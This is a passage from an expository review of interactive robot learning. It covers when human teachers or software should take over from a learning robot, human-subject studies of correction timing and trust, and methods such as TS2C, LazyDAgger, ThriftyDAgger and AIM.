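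A competent robot is the most tedious to supervise, because the person waits so long between mistakes. Saunders and colleagues suggested using learners that seek out dangers early, and calling the person only when the learner nears a dangerous or unfamiliar situation. They added that the software making these calls must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes a proposal by Hilleli and El-Yaniv that also automates the intervention. People train a detector of unsafe states, and when it detects one, a safe policy trained on human demonstrations takes control. The system can therefore redirect the learner instead of only vetoing an action.

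### Spending a limited amount of advice

If a teacher can help only a fixed number of times, the timing of that help matters more. Torrey and Taylor studied this in *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), with programs as both teacher and student. The teacher had already mastered the task and could give advice at most n times, each time telling the student which action to take. It couldn't inspect the student's policy. They compared four rules for when to advise.

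| Rule | When the teacher gives advice |
|---|---|
| Early advising | In the first n states that the student meets |
| Importance advising | When the choice of action matters enough |
| Mistake correcting | When the choice matters enough and the student has announced a wrong action |
| Predictive advising | When the choice matters enough and the teacher predicts a wrong action |

They define the importance of a state as the largest Q-value of any action there minus the smallest. In the earlier example of a cup held just above the shelf, lowering it gently had a Q-value of 0.81 and letting go about 0.2, so the importance is about 0.61. If the arm is crossing open space, every small movement might have a Q-value close to 0.8, so the importance is near zero and the teacher should save the advice.

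In Pac-Man, the teacher could give 1,000 pieces of advice, about half as many as the moves in one well-played game. Even this small amount made many students learn faster. Importance advising was usually a little better than early advising, and mistake correcting was better still. Predictive advising depended on how well the teacher could guess the student's next move. With students that used a simple description of the game, the teacher guessed right 79% of the time, and predictive advising matched mistake correcting. When a teacher with a more sophisticated description advised these students, accuracy fell to 61%, and predictive advising did slightly worse than importance advising.

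The second task was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The teacher could give advice 100 times and guessed the student's action correctly only about half the time. In three of the four comparisons, predictive advising was no better than early advising. The results probably favor the other rules somewhat over early advising, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten importance thresholds for each teacher and reported the best, whereas early advising has no threshold to adjust.

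The importance measure doesn't account for what the student is likely to do. An arm that always lowers cups gently needs no advice above the shelf, even if letting go there would be disastrous. Mistake correcting solves this problem, but it still measures importance by the whole range of Q-values, so it uses up advice on a trivial error if some other action would have been terrible.

Torrey and Taylor's best rule also requires students to announce their actions. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, developed a way for the teacher to learn how to distribute its advice, partly to avoid this requirement. They point out that a person playing a game could never be expected to announce each move beforehand. This is less of an obstacle for robots, since some, such as those using SPARC, already propose their actions to the teacher. Fachantidis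 and colleagues also found that an adviser should be judged by both its average score and the variability of its scores relative to that average.

More recent work sets the budget as a rate. In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), a chess program may override a human player in at most a given fraction of positions on average, and it tries to choose the positions where an override helps most. The program aims to improve the player's results while it is helping, but a robot's teacher also has to consider how the robot will perform after the help ends.

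### Judging actions by their value

Unless the teacher is very good, it works badly to take over whenever the robot does something the teacher wouldn't do. *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learning car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The learner wants to overtake, but its cautious teacher prefers to follow. If the teacher takes over at every disagreement, the learner never completes an overtake and so never finds out that overtaking works.

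In their method, TS2C (Teacher-Student Shared Control), the teacher takes over only if

(value of the teacher's action) − (value of the learner's action) > ε,

where both values are Q-values that assume the teacher acts from then on, and ε is a tolerance that the engineers choose. If ε is 0.05, a teacher who would lower a cup with a Q-value of 0.81 tolerates a different movement worth 0.78 but not letting go, which is worth 0.2. Ross and colleagues' limit for DAgger depends on the same gap.

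The rule limits how far the shared attempts can fall short of the teacher's performance. At every step that the learner controls, the expected loss compared with the teacher is at most ε. With discounting, the total loss is therefore at most ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 0.1. The limit is lower if the teacher takes over some of the time. Xue and colleagues proved a limit for the case where the teacher takes over when the two disagree, but it grows with 1/(1 − γ)². Their limit also caps how far the shared attempts can exceed the teacher's performance, not just how far they can fall short.

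In a driving simulator, learners trained with strong, middling or weak teachers, all of them computer policies. With TS2C, the learners ended up about equally good with all three and outperformed the weaker teachers. With EGPO, an earlier method in which the teacher intervenes when its action differs from the learner's, the weaker teachers held the learners back. TS2C's teacher also soon intervened much less, while EGPO's kept intervening often.

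These results depend on good estimates of value, which the software learned from rewards in a simulator. To guard against bad estimates, Xue and colleagues trained several value networks and let the teacher take over when the networks' estimates differed too much. The rule is also biased towards the teacher's style, because it scores each action as if the teacher will finish the attempt. A bold manoeuvre that only the learner could complete therefore looks worse than it is.

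Newer systems apply similar ideas to real robot arms, partly to save the labour that Saunders and colleagues worried about. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a single low value is a poor reason to intervene, because an arm often passes through unpromising states while it makes contact with an object or adjusts its grip. The software instead adds up how far recent progress has fallen short of an expected rate. If the shortfall persists, the software looks up a similar past failure, retrieves a good state that the arm later reached, and steers the arm towards a similar state.

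On five tasks, this reduced the share of training steps under human control to 14.6%, from 34.3% with HIL-SERL, a system in which a person makes the corrections. Average success rose from 81% to 88%, but with 20 test attempts per task, the difference is only seven successes in 100 and could be due to chance.

While the robot trains, Lin and colleagues' UniIntervene++ learns the value of three options: leaving the robot's policy in control, steering the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or handing control to a program written for the task. Each use of help carries a small penalty, which corresponds to c in the decision rule. In a different set of five tasks, humans controlled 0.77% of steps, compared with 54.03% with HIL-SERL, and the success rate was 89.67%, compared with 83.67%.

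However, automated or human assistance still controlled 56% of training steps on average across the tasks. When Lin and colleagues removed the task-specific program, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. A person also stood by to take over in an emergency. Much of the saving therefore came from replacing hours of steering with programming done in advance.

### The assistance dilemma

Teachers of people face the same choice. In 2007, the education researchers Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven called it the *assistance dilemma* because help gives students information they lack but can also take away the chance to work something out. *Assistance dilemma*, from the Pittsburgh research centre LearnLab, describes it as a central dispute between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning. LearnLab's researchers want to find the best level of help for a given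 goal and a given student's knowledge, and don't expect either side to win.

Pavlik and Koedinger, in *Generalizing the Assistance Formula*, express this as a ratio:

learning per unit of cost = [P × S_b + (1 − P) × F_b] / [P × S_c + (1 − P) × F_c].

P is the student's chance of success, S_b and F_b are the benefits of succeeding and failing, and S_c and F_c are their costs. More help raises P, but a success with a lot of help may teach less. Suppose a failure always has a benefit of 0.1 and a cost of 2, and a success always has a cost of 1. With little help, the student succeeds 30% of the time and each success has a benefit of 1. With moderate help, the success rate is 70% and the benefit is 0.8, and with a great deal of help they are 95% and 0.3. The formula then gives about 0.22, 0.45 and 0.28, so moderate help is best. Pavlik and Koedinger's models produce this kind of inverted U as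 the amount of help varies.

The evidence from human tutoring is mixed. VanLehn and colleagues (2007) cite a study by Wood and Middleton in which children learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next step. Three tutors mostly showed the child the whole solution and then asked the child to copy it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". But that was only three tutors, and Smit and colleagues' much larger experiment found no such advantage for help fitted to the learner. The best kind of help also depends on the subject. Shah and colleagues report that studying many worked examples speeds up learning some skills, such as solving mathematics problems, but slows down learning foreign vocabulary.

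Part of the dilemma doesn't carry over to robots. People can stop paying attention when someone shows them everything, and they often remember an answer better after working it out. A neural network doesn't lose attention in this sense, and training can use a recorded correction whether or not the robot first tried to work out the answer. Shah and colleagues warn that many assumptions about human learners weaken or disappear when the learner is a machine. HG-DAgger adds only the teacher's takeovers to the training data, so the robot learns nothing directly from a failure that the teacher watches without stepping in. Holding back helps such a robot only by letting it reach states where a correction would be useful.

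Help can also hinder a robot. Xue and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much the situations in the training data can differ from those the robot will meet alone. This limit rises in proportion to the teacher's share of control, weighted by how differently the teacher and robot would act. A robot that has had constant help may therefore be poorly prepared to work without it.

Help can also hide how capable the robot has become, so UniIntervene++ regularly withholds its automatic help for a while, even when help looks like the better option, and checks how far the policy gets. On the ring task, the policy's share of control grew from 36% to 91% as its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. Lin and colleagues didn't test how much these trial periods contributed to the gains.

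A third problem arises when the teacher and the robot have different solutions to the task. Torrey and Taylor warned that too much advice could slow a student that differs greatly from its teacher. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the example of a person who steers the robot towards a grasp from one side when it is learning to grasp from the other.

There is still little direct evidence that too much help harms robot learning. None of Torrey and Taylor's teachers made a student worse, though each could give only a small amount of advice. The clearest case is EGPO, where weak teachers held learners back, but the poor quality of their help was as much a problem as the amount. Too little help can certainly prevent a robot from learning a task. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, an arm that trained without assistance never learned to move the ring or fold a towel.

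The harms and benefits of failure also differ between robots and children. Engineers can copy what one arm learns from a broken cup to every arm that runs the same policy, which can make V very large. They can also let a robot fail in simulation, where L is close to zero. Saunders and colleagues caution that simulation works less well for tasks that involve people, because nobody can simulate human behaviour accurately enough for many of them.

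## When do people actually step in?

Software that learns from corrections usually relies on the assumption that people step in exactly when the robot is about to fail, so it treats a correction as evidence that the robot's behaviour was wrong and silence as evidence that it was acceptable. Experiments with human supervisors suggest that this assumption is roughly right about which attempts people correct, but poorly predicts when they step in during an attempt. Both depend on what the person has come to expect of the robot.

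### A competent robot and an incompetent one

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption with 60 people from a university community. Each person supervised 64 attempts by a robot arm to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour, and could grab the arm at any time and push it somewhere else. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn a bonus for successful placements. In fact, everyone received the full bonus, and the arm followed paths fixed in advance, so the researchers knew how each attempt would have ended if the person had not intervened.

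The experiment varied two things. One was the robot's *competence*, the share of attempts in which its planned path ended at the right hole. This was 75% for the competent robot and 25% for the incompetent one. Half of the failing paths ended at a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half missed the holes.

The other was *legibility*, or how easily an onlooker can tell from a movement where the arm is going. *Predictable* motion takes a short, efficient path, which looks natural to someone who already knows the target. But if two holes are side by side, the arm may be most of the way there before anyone can tell which one it is heading for. *Legible* motion exaggerates the direction, for example by swinging left early if the target is the left-hand hole. *Illegible* motion starts towards holes the robot doesn't plan to visit. Two levels of competence and three of legibility make six versions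 of the robot, and ten people supervised each.

Wang and colleagues measured timing in three ways: the seconds before the first correction, the fraction of the planned path remaining, and the *task objective divergence*. To calculate the divergence, they used the arm's motion so far to estimate how probable each possible target hole was, then measured how far these probabilities were from the correct target. The divergence is zero if the motion clearly shows that the arm is heading for the correct hole.

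They also calculated two error rates. The *missed correction rate* is the share of planned failures that the person let happen, and the *unnecessary correction rate* is the share of planned successes that the person corrected. The competent robot had 16 planned failures and 48 planned successes. Someone who corrected 15 of the failures and 6 of the successes would have a missed correction rate of 1/16, or about 6%, and an unnecessary correction rate of 6/48, or 12.5%.

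| Average | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corrections | 11.3% of planned failures | 2.8% of planned failures |
| Unnecessary corrections | 2.0% of planned successes | 9.8% of planned successes |
| Time before the first correction, legible motion | 14.8 seconds | 13.6 seconds |
| Time before the first correction, predictable motion | 14.3 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Path still to come, legible motion | 4.4% | 16.1% |
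| Path still to come, predictable motion | 4.6% | 14.2% |

People corrected the competent robot earlier, when it had diverged less from the right target, as long as its motion was legible or predictable. They caught nearly all its failures but interfered with about one in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded. With the incompetent robot, they waited longer and missed more failures, though they still corrected it far more often overall because it failed three times as often. Legibility had no detectable effect on how often people missed failures or interfered unnecessarily.

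The usual assumption held up in this test as a rough guide to which attempts people correct. Even in the worse case, people intervened in almost nine in ten failures, and they left at least nine in ten successes alone.

### Expectations and trust

Wang and colleagues had predicted three effects of robot competence, and the results showed the opposite of each. They reasoned that people would trust a competent robot, and so give it more time and overlook some of its failures, but would distrust an incompetent robot and correct it needlessly.

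The researchers now suggest that people have high expectations of a competent robot and step in at the first sign that it may fall short, while they let an incompetent robot continue until it is clearly about to fail. This explanation fits the data, but it remains a proposal because the experiment didn't measure what people expected before each attempt.

This result is odd under the decision rule (p − q)L > c + V, because a robot that usually fails has a high p, so a supervisor should need less evidence before stepping in. People may have done the reverse because of the effort involved, since the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections in an hour and the competent one only 16. Tiredness alone doesn't explain it well, because people missed fewer corrections in the second half of the session than in the first. People also believed the incompetent robot was learning, so they may have thought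 it would learn something from finishing a bad attempt, which would raise V.

The difference in missed corrections persisted after people had time to get used to the robot. When the researchers excluded the first 32 attempts, people still missed 8.2% of needed corrections with the incompetent robot and 0.8% with the competent one. The difference in unnecessary corrections was less consistent. It was about the same size in the second half (2.1% with the incompetent robot and 9.1% with the competent one), but fell just short of statistical significance when the researchers excluded only the first eight attempts. The rate of unnecessary corrections also varied widely between people. With the competent robot, it averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so a few very active supervisors probably account for much of the average.

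The evidence on timing is weaker than the evidence on error rates. The statistical tests on timing treat about 1,950 corrections as independent, but they came from only 60 people, each with their own habits, so the differences look more certain than they are. The tests on error rates use one figure per person, so they avoid this problem. The timing averages also include unnecessary corrections, which made up a larger share of the corrections given to the competent robot. If people make those corrections early, part of the difference in timing comes from which attempts they corrected rather than how quickly they judged a given mistake.

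With only ten people per version, the study could easily have missed an effect of legibility. Because the robot only appeared to learn, nobody saw a correction take effect. A robot that really learns may become competent within a session, and the experiment can't show how quickly people would adjust their expectations.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless suggest, among other advice to designers, that a competent robot might occasionally make deliberate, harmless mistakes to reduce unnecessary corrections. Their data give little support for this, because they compared robots that failed in a quarter and three quarters of attempts, and neither closely resembles a robot that performs well with an occasional mistake.

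### How long people wait

A follow-up, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), used the same task and data from 120 people. Only 6.5% of first corrections came before the arm had covered 70% of its path, and many came right at the end.

Waiting made sense in this task, because the person could still push the arm to the right hole at the last moment. But people also wait when late help is useless. In a pilot study for *Towards Learning Interpretable Features from Interventions* (Hedlund-Botti, Moorman and colleagues, 2024), 13 people watched a four-legged robot with an arm do household chores and could stop it with a button. Many didn't press the button until it was too late to fix the robot's mistake, for example after it had swept all the plastic "broken glass" onto the floor.

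Some participants may not have anticipated a failure because they didn't consider the behaviour a failure. Participants gave an average rating of 5.6 out of 10 to attempts to put away a bottle of bleach that the researchers had designed as clear failures, partly because not everyone minded the robot bumping into things. Successful attempts to load a dishwasher averaged only 5.9, because the robot dropped the dish from too high. When the researchers recorded a missed correction, the participant may therefore have disagreed that one was needed. The researchers planned to tell later participants that collisions count as mistakes, and to add a second button for warning that something might be about to go wrong.

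Under the *Boltzmann model*, a common formula for predicting when people will intervene, a correction becomes exponentially more likely as the robot's behaviour gets worse by a single measure, such as the length of its path. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald compared a neural network that received only this measure with one that received seven features of the motion, including how directly the arm was heading for the target and how abruptly it changed direction. The network with seven features was better at predicting whether people would step in, and mostly better at predicting when. Its predictions improved when the researchers removed distance to the target from its inputs, which suggests that people paid more attention to how the arm was moving than to how far it had left to go.

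They also concluded that people respond to the whole movement so far, not just the current position. An arm that wandered to a point above the shelf may therefore prompt a correction where an arm that went straight there would not. Teegavarapu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about their eight supervisors, who tended to take over when progress had stalled rather than after a single bad action.

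Experience with robots also affects how long people wait. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnel systems. They could intervene once in each, by setting a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers had built in a place where the robot would get stuck or turn the wrong way, and every participant saw the same recording up to the moment they intervened.

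The 11 novices stepped in earlier than the 11 people with moderate experience and the five experienced operators. The novices mostly reacted to obvious signs of trouble, such as a robot that had stopped, was close to a wall or was returning to areas it had already covered. The more experienced people gave the robot time to free itself. One participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes got free in that time.

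Their patience seems to have helped. The researchers continued the simulation from each intervention and measured how much of the tunnel the robot then explored. It covered more ground after help from the moderately and very experienced groups than on its own, but help from novices made no significant difference. Novices were still about as confident in their interventions as the experienced operators. In one of the four tunnels, the robot did better alone than with human help, because it had no serious trouble until near the end and few people noticed the wrong turn it took there. These differences need confirming, because there were only five experienced operators and the tests again treat several missions by the same person as independent.

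### What people say would make them help

Some of the reasons people give for helping a robot have nothing to do with an approaching failure. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people recordings of two simulated robots learning tasks. A cleaning robot had to collect dirt without breaking vases, and a robot arm had to push a box of medication to a patient. Everyone watched clips from early, middle and late in each robot's training and wrote how they would help it learn, which produced 204 answers.

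The researchers sorted the answers into a framework they call TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A *trigger* is the behaviour that prompts the teacher to act, an *objective* is what the teacher wants to change, a *signal* is how the teacher conveys it, and a *strategy* is the teacher's overall approach. The researchers found that people judge a possible trigger in three respects.

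| What the teacher judges | Possible judgements | Examples from the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A pattern or a one-off event | The arm often overshoots, or it sometimes lurches sideways |
| Standard of comparison | The robot's own progress or the demands of the task | Its aim has improved, or it fails even to touch the box |
| Agreement with the teacher's goals | Wanted or unwanted | It is doing very well, or its movements are too erratic |

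These judgements combine into eight kinds of trigger. The assumption that people step in when the robot is about to fail covers only the triggers that are unwanted and fall short of the task's demands. Under the framework, a teacher may also praise progress, or tolerate a clumsy movement because it is better than the last one. Some people would act without a trigger, for example by removing some of the vases before the robot could hit them, and others wanted to give the robot better sensors.

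Teachers also held back deliberately. Hilpert and colleagues call this *withholding* when the aim is to encourage independence or to test what the robot has learned. One participant would avoid moving anything once the robot had begun to learn the best path. They call the overall strategy of leaving the robot to explore *laissez-faire*, and distinguish it from *satisfied supervision*, where the teacher stays out because the robot seems to have mastered the task. Laissez-faire can also come from resignation, as with a participant who had run out of ideas. From the lack of correction alone, a robot can't determine which of these reasons applies, or whether the teacher was watching.

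Participants in this study could not intervene. Hilpert and colleagues chose this design because, they argued, people who teach a live robot adapt their feedback to its quirks, which hides what they would naturally do. The drawback is that the answers show what people think of doing when they have no time pressure, no effort to make and nothing to lose. The researchers also asked participants how they would help, not whether they would, so the answers can't show how often a teacher holds back. One researcher did the main coding, although colleagues reviewed it and 26 people checked the framework in a workshop. The study is therefore better evidence for the variety of reasons than for how common each one is.

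### Trust and attention over longer periods

Most of the evidence on how trust affects interventions comes from driving simulators, and many of these experiments measure requested takeovers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a 2026 review, defines takeover time as the interval between such a request and the start of manual driving. *ELI*, a 2026 paper on a conversational driving assistant, points out that a fast response is not necessarily a good one, because the driver may take control without understanding the surrounding traffic.

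Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, counted how often drivers took over without being asked. Forty people rode in a simulated car that drove itself along a motorway while they were free to watch videos. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily, the car swerved slightly four times, and the drivers believed that half their pay depended on how the drive went. Average trust fell from 5.7 to 3.8 on a seven-point scale, and takeovers rose from 1.32 to 3.32 per drive of about 15 minutes. The share of time drivers spent looking at the videos fell from 42% to 27%.

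The rain, the swerves and the money changed together, so we can't tell whether drivers were responding to the higher stakes or to the worse driving. In a third drive, the car swerved strongly into the next lane twice. Trust dropped by about a third after the first swerve, then recovered over several minutes of normal driving. Drivers watched the road more after the failure, but this also wore off.

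In these drives, lower trust went with more interventions, as Wang and colleagues had originally expected for their robot arm. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) examines how people behave when a machine gives them no reason for distrust. In a simulator, 22 people made five 25-minute trips over about two weeks in a car that steered and braked by itself. The drivers still had to watch the road, and a camera system warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds.

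The car drove without error until near the end of the fifth trip, when it headed for a construction barrier without slowing down or giving a warning. Nineteen of the 22 drivers either intervened only after passing a speed-limit sign that the car had ignored or didn't intervene at all, and two crashed. For eight drivers, including those two, the time left before a collision fell below 1.5 seconds. Yet the share of time drivers spent looking away from the road stayed at about 20% throughout the five trips. Individual glances away seemed to get longer up to the fourth trip, but the researchers didn't test this statistically.

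Another 23 people drove the same route in a car that handed back control five times per trip, each time announcing that it couldn't handle the situation. They trusted the car less, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that knowing its limits kept drivers watching and improved their interventions. The two groups took part several months apart and weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have contributed.

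Good performance made people quicker to correct a robot arm but slow to rescue a car, most likely because the car was much more reliable than the arm. Wang and colleagues' competent robot still failed in a quarter of attempts, so its supervisors had regular reminders to watch, and they had nothing else to do. The car had not failed once in nearly two hours of driving, and its drivers had a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach. A robot that improves through teaching may move from the first situation to the second. Its teacher could then become stricter as the robot gets better and inattentive once it hardly ever fails, but neither experiment followed anyone through that change.

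People also differ in how their trust responds to the same performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 51 people who supervised an autonomous robotic system and could intervene. It classed 59.2% as "ambivalent" in their response to the system's performance, 32.6% as pessimistic and 8.2% as optimistic. If trust affects when people intervene, two teachers could correct identical robots a different number of times.

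Attention can lapse for reasons unrelated to trust. *Attune* (2026) describes operators of delivery and rescue robots who watch camera feeds for long stretches, and notes that a badly designed display can raise their workload and draw their attention to the wrong things. Nkusi and colleagues cite older research in which long periods of passive watching made people less alert. Supervisors in the hour-long sessions with the robot arm showed no decline in catching failures, but they had to push the arm at least every few minutes.

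## Should the person or the robot decide when help is needed?

People often step in late, and some look away once a machine seems reliable, so engineers have tried making software partly or fully responsible for deciding when a robot needs help. Human-gated schemes such as HG-DAgger leave the decision to the person. In robot-gated schemes, the robot usually requests a takeover when a number computed from its policy crosses a threshold. Many recent robot-gated methods also include a separate trained model, called a gate, that decides who should be in control.

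| Who decides | What the person has to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Watch all the time, and judge when to take over and when to let go | Attention lapses, or the person corrects behaviour that would have succeeded |
| The robot's policy | Stay within reach, drop other work when called and quickly grasp the situation | The software misses an error, or calls too often |
| A separate model | Provide examples or ratings to train it, then answer its calls | The model copies mistakes in its training data, or misjudges unfamiliar situations |

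### What prompts a request

EnsembleDAgger, a 2019 method, has the robot call a person when several neural networks disagree about how to move. Suppose five networks control the cup arm. Each trains on a different random sample of the same demonstrations, so their actions are similar where examples are plentiful and may differ elsewhere. At every step, the software calculates how much the five proposed movements vary in each direction and averages the results. If the average is above a threshold, the arm calls the person. The disagreement serves as a measure of *novelty*, meaning how unlike the training data a situation is.

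Another possible trigger is the predicted difference between the robot's action and the expert's. Zhang and Cho (2016) used it in SafeDAgger, a method described in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They recorded an expert's steering in many situations and labelled a situation unsafe if the squared difference between the expert's steering and the policy's was above 0.0025. About a fifth of the first examples were labelled unsafe. They trained a second network to predict these labels from the camera image, so the car could detect unsafe situations without consulting the expert.

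The expert was a program in a racing simulator. A policy trained only on demonstrations drove the test tracks perfectly when the expert took over at every predicted deviation. The expert was in control 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the policy drove perfectly on its own.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) argue in *ThriftyDAgger* that novelty and a difference in actions are not enough to decide when the robot needs help. Setting an object on a crowded shelf may be familiar to the robot and still require precision. A small difference from the expert's action can ruin a grasp, while even a large one hardly matters when the gripper is crossing open space. They therefore added an estimate of *risk*, which is 1 minus the Q-value of the robot's action when the only reward is for completing the task. In the earlier cup example, lowering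 the cup gently has a Q-value of 0.81, so its risk is 0.19, while letting go has a risk of about 0.8.

ThriftyDAgger requests help if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold. The supervisor chooses a budget for help, such as 1% of time steps, and the software sets each threshold at the level that 1% of the robot's past states exceeded.

### The cost of changing hands

A person who answers a request has to stop other work, get to the controls and understand what is happening. Earlier in 2021, Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, included this time in a formula for the supervisor's burden:

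B = L × C + D.

C is the number of times control changes hands in either direction, D is the number of actions the person supplies, and L is the time one change takes, measured in actions. If L is 5, ten takeovers of two actions each involve 20 changes of control and 20 actions from the person, so the burden, L × C + D, is 5 × 20 + 20 = 120. Two takeovers of ten actions each also involve 20 actions but only four changes, so the burden is 5 × 4 + 20 = 40.

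Fewer takeovers can put less burden on the person even if they steer more. Two takeovers of 20 actions each have a burden of 4L + 40, which is less than the 20L + 20 for ten takeovers totaling 20 actions whenever L is above 1.25.

SafeDAgger tends to produce many short takeovers because it uses the same threshold to request help and to return control. If the threshold is 0.5 and the predicted difference wavers between 0.4 and 0.6, control passes back and forth repeatedly. LazyDAgger requests help above one threshold and returns control only below a lower one, say 0.1, so the same wavering causes a single takeover. Engineers call this gap between thresholds *hysteresis*. During a takeover, LazyDAgger can also measure the difference instead of predicting it, by comparing the person's movement with the one the policy would have made.

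The researchers tested both rules on a two-armed robot that had to smooth, align and fold a cloth. The policy had learned from 20 demonstrations and did not learn further during the test, so the results show only how well the requests for help rescued the task. In ten attempts under each condition, the robot never succeeded alone, succeeded twice with SafeDAgger's rule and succeeded eight times with LazyDAgger's. With SafeDAgger, control changed hands 53 times and the person supplied 34 actions. With LazyDAgger, control changed hands 21 times and the person supplied 43 actions. LazyDAgger was therefore less of a burden if each change of control took more than 0.28 times as long as an action. In a simulation of a four-legged robot, the break-even point was 7.6 times as long as an action, so SafeDAgger's shorter takeovers may suit an operator whose hand is already on the joystick.

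### Requests compared with constant watching

Hoque and colleagues compared ThriftyDAgger, in which the software decides when the person should help, with HG-DAgger, in which the person decides. In their simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, the policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts with ThriftyDAgger and 57 with HG-DAgger. However, in successful training attempts, the person supplied an average of 44 actions with ThriftyDAgger and 20 with HG-DAgger. The ThriftyDAgger policy may therefore have done better because it had more human examples, rather than because the software chose better moments for help.

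A second experiment gives better evidence about the burden of watching. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots on the same task. With ThriftyDAgger, they played a card-matching game until a robot asked for help. With HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots and had no game. The robots completed an average of 9.2 tasks with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with HG-DAgger, although people took over less often with ThriftyDAgger (7.9 times against 10.6). People also reported less mental load and frustration with ThriftyDAgger. SafeDAgger called people 22 times on average, and the robots completed only 3.0 tasks, so requests help only if the software makes them sparingly. The study doesn't show whether a person watching a single robot would also do better with requests.

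### The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism

If a robot requests help only when its uncertainty passes a fixed threshold, it can miss moments when it needs help and ask when it doesn't. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, give two examples from MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with uncertainty measured by disagreement between networks. In one, the car ahead suddenly turned right and a human would have taken over, but the disagreement was too low to trigger a request. In the other, the learner could already handle a curve, but the disagreement was high enough to trigger a request. Disagreement falls as a situation becomes common in the data, even if the policy keeps acting wrongly there. It can also stay high after the policy has learned the right action.

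Their method, AIM, instead learns a *proxy Q-function*. A high value means that the expert would probably intervene if the robot took that action. Ordinary Q-values, by contrast, estimate reward.

1. The expert watches the first two attempts and takes over when necessary.
2. For each state in which the expert acted, the software labels the expert's action −1. It labels the current policy's action +1 if the squared difference between the two actions is greater than a tolerance ε. If the difference is smaller, the policy's action gets no label.
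3. Training also pulls the value of each step towards γ times the highest value at the next step. High values therefore spread back to the moments before a mistake, including states where the expert never intervened.
4. The robot requests help when the value of its action is above the level that the top 5% of values reach in states from its own driving.
5. The expert keeps control until the squared difference is no larger than ε, which is set to the average squared difference over the expert's stored actions.

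As the policy comes to match the expert, fewer of its actions get the label +1, so requests should become rarer. On a simple test road, the car requested help only near traffic cones and a roadblock after 2,000 training steps. After 4,000 steps it requested none, while ThriftyDAgger was still requesting help near the cones.

Cai and colleagues also tested AIM in heavier traffic and in MiniGrid, where a learner moves through a grid of rooms and opens doors to reach a goal. Each method could use at most 2,000 steps of the expert's time. The table gives the learner's success rate without help.

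| Method | Who requests or starts a takeover | MetaDrive | MiniGrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Nobody | 33% | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 61% | 20% |
| PVP, which learns values from takeovers | Expert | 62% | 34% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Learner | 60% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Learner | 58% | 42% |
| AIM | Learner | 82% | 63% |
| The expert driving alone | – | 84% | 78% |

In MetaDrive, AIM's success rate fell to 57% without step 3, so anticipating mistakes seems to matter a great deal.

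The comparison with human-gated methods depends on how the researchers counted the expert's time. They counted watching the same as steering, so the HG-DAgger car drove only 2,000 steps in total before the budget ran out, while the AIM car drove about 7,700. Counting them equally is reasonable if watching is as tiring as steering, but it favours AIM if watching is easier. AIM's lead over the other robot-gated methods doesn't depend on this choice.

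These tests used a neural network as the expert and involved no people. In the first two attempts, the network took over whenever its action differed enough from the learner's. AIM therefore had to learn a consistent rule, whereas the people who supervised Wang and colleagues' robot arm often waited until its movement was nearly over. The labels also count an action that differs from the expert's as a mistake, so a learner with an overly cautious expert would call for help whenever it tried to overtake.

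### Gates that learn from ratings, results and progress

*Agent-gated shared autonomy* has a separate gate that learns from people's judgements of its requests. Xue, An and Yan point out in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that a gate trained to copy people's takeovers also copies their excessive caution. In their method, the person answers a request, controls the car for four steps, and then rates whether the request was justified and whether this takeover went better than the last. From these ratings, the gate learns the long-term value of calling the person and of leaving the learner in control, and it chooses the option with the higher value.

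In MetaDrive, students with little or no experience of the simulator trained cars despite random control delays. The trained cars succeeded in 40% of test drives, compared with 17% and 19% for two human-gated methods. People had to watch or steer for 7,900 of the 20,000 training steps, rather than all of them. On a five-point scale, they rated the concentration required at 1.6, compared with 4.5 and 4.7 for the human-gated methods, and their anxiety at 2.0, compared with 3.5 and 4.3. A gate that only predicted failures got similar ratings (2.0 for concentration and 2.2 for anxiety), but its cars never completed a test drive successfully. The lower ratings probably came mostly from not having to watch constantly.

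The person rates only the requests the gate makes, so if the gate fails to request help before a crash, nobody directly labels the missed request as a mistake.

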